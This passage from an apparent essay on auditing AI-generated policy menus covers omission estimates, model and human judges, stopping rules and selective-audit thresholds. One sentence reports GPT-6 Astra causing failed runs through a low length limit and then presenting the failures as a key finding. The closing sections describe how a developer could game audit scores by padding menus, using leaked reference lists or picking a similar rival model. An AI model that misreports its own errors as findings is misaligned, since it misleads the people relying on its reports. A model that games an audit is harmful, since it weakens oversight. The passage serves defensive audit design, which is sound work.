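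| Strict (keeps 10% of pairs and 90% of matches) | 450 | 3.8 | 12 |

Each lost match makes an option look missing even though the menu contains it. With the strict filter, 192 options would look missing, including 12 that are on the menu. At about a minute each, a person could compare all 192 with the whole menu in 3.2 hours, which should recover most of the 12. The total would then be 7 hours instead of 37.5.

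A language model could judge all 4,500 pairs for about $25 at Fable 5.2's prices, assuming 200 input and 100 output tokens per pair. Its false matches are a bigger problem than its price, because every rival option has 15 chances to match something by mistake. If the model wrongly accepts 2 per cent of pairs, the chance that a missing option appears to be in the menu is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26 per cent.

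About 47 of the 180 missing options would then disappear from the results. A person can prevent this by checking the pairs the model accepts. There would be only about 200 in all, which would take under two hours.

### Whether models can judge merit

Judging merit is the most expensive step, so it's the one auditors would most like to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

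The test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both scores. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would make the same choice 77 per cent of the time. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing.

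Baig and colleagues also tested five of the models at several levels of reasoning effort. Only Fable 5 consistently improved with more effort, from 48 per cent at the low setting to 60 per cent at the highest. The test had only 92 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. In an earlier test, *TastyBench*, leading models were also poor at predicting how quickly research papers would gather citations.

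*TASTE* identified causes for some of the models' errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points when both proposals answered the same one, though there were only 18 such pairs. An auditor who uses a model judge should show it each pair in both orders, and could test whether hiding the city's original question changes the result.

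To see what a 60 per cent judge would do in an audit, assume that merit and the judge's scores are both normally distributed. If their correlation is ρ, the judge picks the better of two random options with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31, and 77 per cent to about 0.75. If the weaker judge discards the half of the options it rates lowest, it will lose an option from the top 5 per cent about a quarter of the time. For the stronger judge, the figure is 1 or 2 per cent.

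A weak judge also loses most of the benefit of a long list. The best of 100 options is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, but the option that the 60 per cent judge rates highest is only 0.31 × 2.5 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations better. A perfect judge choosing from three options would do slightly better than that. These calculations treat the researchers' preferences as the true measure of merit. A model would also probably do worse on random pairs than on the 92 tested, which were easier because of the required gap in scores.

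People don't judge merit reliably either. When a researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion when confidence was strong. Researchers most often disagreed because they had different expectations about how a technique would work or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17 per cent of the disagreements.

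Each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, which is the figure used in the cost table. An online commenter on *TASTE* thought this was too little time for a considered opinion, and that the models also had too few resources. More time might help both, but would make the human step more expensive.

*TASTE* involved research proposals, and no similar test seems to exist for policy options. Heat measures could be easier to judge, since an engineer can calculate how much shutters would cool a flat. The auditor only needs to decide whether an option deserves the council's attention, without ranking it exactly, and can leave its merits to the council. In the example, asking one specialist that question instead of asking four for scores would cut the cost of the last step from $4,000 to about $1,000.

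When judging options, a model might also favour its own or ones written in a similar style. The audited system should therefore never judge the rival options, and the auditor should rewrite all the options in one style before another model judges them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models did better at well-defined tasks than at those requiring judgement. This supports using models to match options but not to judge their merit. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automated audit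 could make a similar mistake if a length limit cut off the system's menus and the audit counted the missing endings as omissions.

### When to stop looking

An auditor can decide when to stop by comparing the cost of finding another new option with what it is likely to be worth. Suppose a source has produced 200 options, counting repeats, and 12 of them have appeared only once. The estimated missing mass, the chance that the next option is new, is 12/200 = 6 per cent. If generating, matching and screening each option costs $2, then

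cost of a new option = $2 / 0.06 ≈ $33.

The $2 covers about three minutes of someone's time at $40 an hour. The estimated cost of finding a new option is rough, because 200 draws leave a lot of uncertainty about the missing mass. If the missing mass were 3 per cent, the cost would be $67, and at 10 per cent it would be $20.

Most new options will be useless or no better than what the menu already contains. Let g be the chance that a new option passes the screen and beats the best option found so far, and let V be the average value of such an improvement, allowing for the chance that the city won't adopt it. The auditor should continue as long as

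missing mass × g × V > cost of one draw.

If g is 2 per cent and V is $100,000, a new option is worth $2,000 on average, well above the $33 it costs to find one. The search remains worthwhile until the missing mass falls to $2 / $2,000, or 0.1 per cent. For a small decision with a V of $1,000, a new option is worth only $20, less than the $33 cost, so the auditor should stop now. Both g and V are guesses, but for a citywide heat plan they would have to be far too high for stopping now to be the right choice.

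The $2 figure also assumes that someone spends the same time on every draw, although repeats need no screening once the auditor recognises them. Suppose generating and automatically matching an option costs 5 cents, and screening a new one properly costs $30. The cost of a new option is then

$0.05 / missing mass + $30.

This gives a cost of about $31 when the missing mass is 6 per cent and $40 when it is 0.5 per cent. Under the simpler rule, those costs would be $33 and $400. An auditor with reliable automatic matching can therefore keep searching for much longer, and the main expense is judging whether the new options are any good.

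An auditor who stops sampling from one source can continue with another. Suppose 40 per cent of the ideas from a panel of tenants would be new, and each idea costs $50 to obtain and $2 to screen. A new option from the panel then costs $52 / 0.4 = $130. A new option from the model costs $33, but the panel becomes cheaper once the model's missing mass falls below about 1.5 per cent. Without a small trial of the panel, the auditor would have to guess the 40 per cent figure.

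### Which menus to audit

A city that uses AI for hundreds of decisions can't spend $6,400 auditing each one. The table gives rough costs for three audit designs, based on the same invented wages.

| Design | Cost per menu | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| One list from a second model, with automatic matching | about $4, mostly for an official's five minutes of reading | every menu |
| Human panel | about $10,000 | a random sample of menus |
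| Adversarial search: 500 model proposals and two specialists for a week | about $9,000 | the decisions with the highest stakes |

Running the second model on 500 menus a year would cost about $2,000. The model will miss many of the omissions the two models share, but it only has to improve an occasional decision to pay for itself.

A panel is too expensive to use on every menu, but a random sample can show how often the system leaves out something important. If panels examine 20 menus and find no serious omission, the city can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) of its menus have one that a panel would detect. The 20 panels would cost $200,000, a more realistic expense for a national government, or for several cities using the same system, than for one city. The auditor should select the menus only after the system has written them, so that nobody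 can prepare those menus with extra care.

Adversarial search provides little information about how often omissions occur, but it can improve a particular decision. For a heat plan that will cost millions, $9,000 is a small price for a search, even one that will probably find nothing. The city could also commission a panel, because its members would think about the question without having seen the AI's list.

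Random sampling doesn't use the second model's results. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine random sampling with information already available. An AI system makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. An expert checks every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random share of the rest, and the procedure adjusts the threshold after each error the expert finds.

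For menus, an error could be a serious omission, and the score could be the share of the second model's options that the menu contains. Let α be the share of errors that the city is willing to leave unaudited, γ the chance of a spot check on a menu above the threshold, and η a step size. The threshold changes as follows:

- after an error in a menu below the threshold, it falls by ηα;
- after an error in a spot check, it rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

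With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the threshold falls by 0.005 in the first case and rises by 0.85 in the second. The rise is large because an error found by checking one menu in 20 suggests about 20 errors of that kind. The spot checks are needed because an omission that both models share produces a high score, so an expert would otherwise never see it.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors left unaudited differs from α by at most

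(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors,

where both the share and the number of errors are based on expected counts. Here the numerator is 40, so keeping the difference within 10 percentage points takes 400 menus with serious omissions. A single city may never have that many, but the developer of a widely used system could. The proof also assumes that the expert detects every error in a decision they review, which no panel can do for omissions. The guarantee would therefore cover only the omissions that a panel is able to find. Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on harmful requests, text annotation and data labelling, and applying them to menus is an extrapolation.

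### Padding and leaked lists

Once a developer knows that auditors score menus, it has a reason to improve the score without improving the menu. Padding a menu with extra options can raise its coverage, but it also lengthens the audit. Comparing a menu of 60 options with 300 rival options by hand would take 150 hours instead of 37.5, and the official who receives the menu has to read all 60. Limiting the number of options prevents padding. Where the system chooses the length, the auditor can score just the first eight or ten options, which a busy official is most likely to consider.

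Vague options such as "support vulnerable residents" can also raise a score if the judge is lenient. The auditor can let each menu option match only one reference option and require every option to specify who would do what. A developer could still split one measure into several options, so someone should read a few of the highest-scoring menus.

Reference sets can also leak into training data. If an auditor publishes the heat measures that a system omitted, the next version may learn to list them. Cities that ask about heat would benefit, but a high score on that question would no longer show that the system gives complete lists for flooding or traffic. Rival models may learn the same measures. Their answers would then overlap more with the audited system's and with each other's, which would make estimates of the number of unseen options too low.

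Baig and colleagues share their test only with AI safety researchers who request it. A public audit must be more open, because the council needs to see the missing options and residents need to see which ones the screeners rejected. The auditor could publish each reference set after the audit and use new questions for the next one. Keeping some reference sets secret also lets the auditor test for leaks. If the system covers 80 per cent of the published sets but only 45 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, it has probably learned the published answers.

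### Who pays and who chooses the rivals

The choice of rivals can affect an audit's result more than the budget does. In the earlier example of two models that each omit 40 per cent of the good options, raising the correlation between their omissions from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number of gaps found by three-quarters. A developer could get this lower count by choosing a very similar rival, at the same cost and without falsifying anything.

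City officials also have a stake in the audit. The department that asked for the menu may not want to hear that it overlooked a cheaper option, and the department that pays for the audit may prefer to stop early. A tenants' union or a landlords' association would have reason to keep paying for searches until the option it already wants turns up.

One solution is to separate payment from control. The developer or the city could pay a fixed fee, while an independent auditor chooses the rivals and screeners before anyone sees the menu. The auditor would set the stopping rule in advance and report every source it used, including any that yielded no new options. This arrangement is weaker if the developer can choose a different auditor next time, so the body that relies on the menus should appoint the auditor.

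Cities could also share costs, since many face the same heat. In the earlier example, generating the options, removing duplicates and judging merit cost about $4,200, or $42 each if 100 cities split it. Each city would still have to match its own menu against the shared options and check its own legal powers. Sharing would increase the risk of leaks. Any option missing from the shared set would also go unnoticed in all 100 cities, so some of the savings should pay for local panels.
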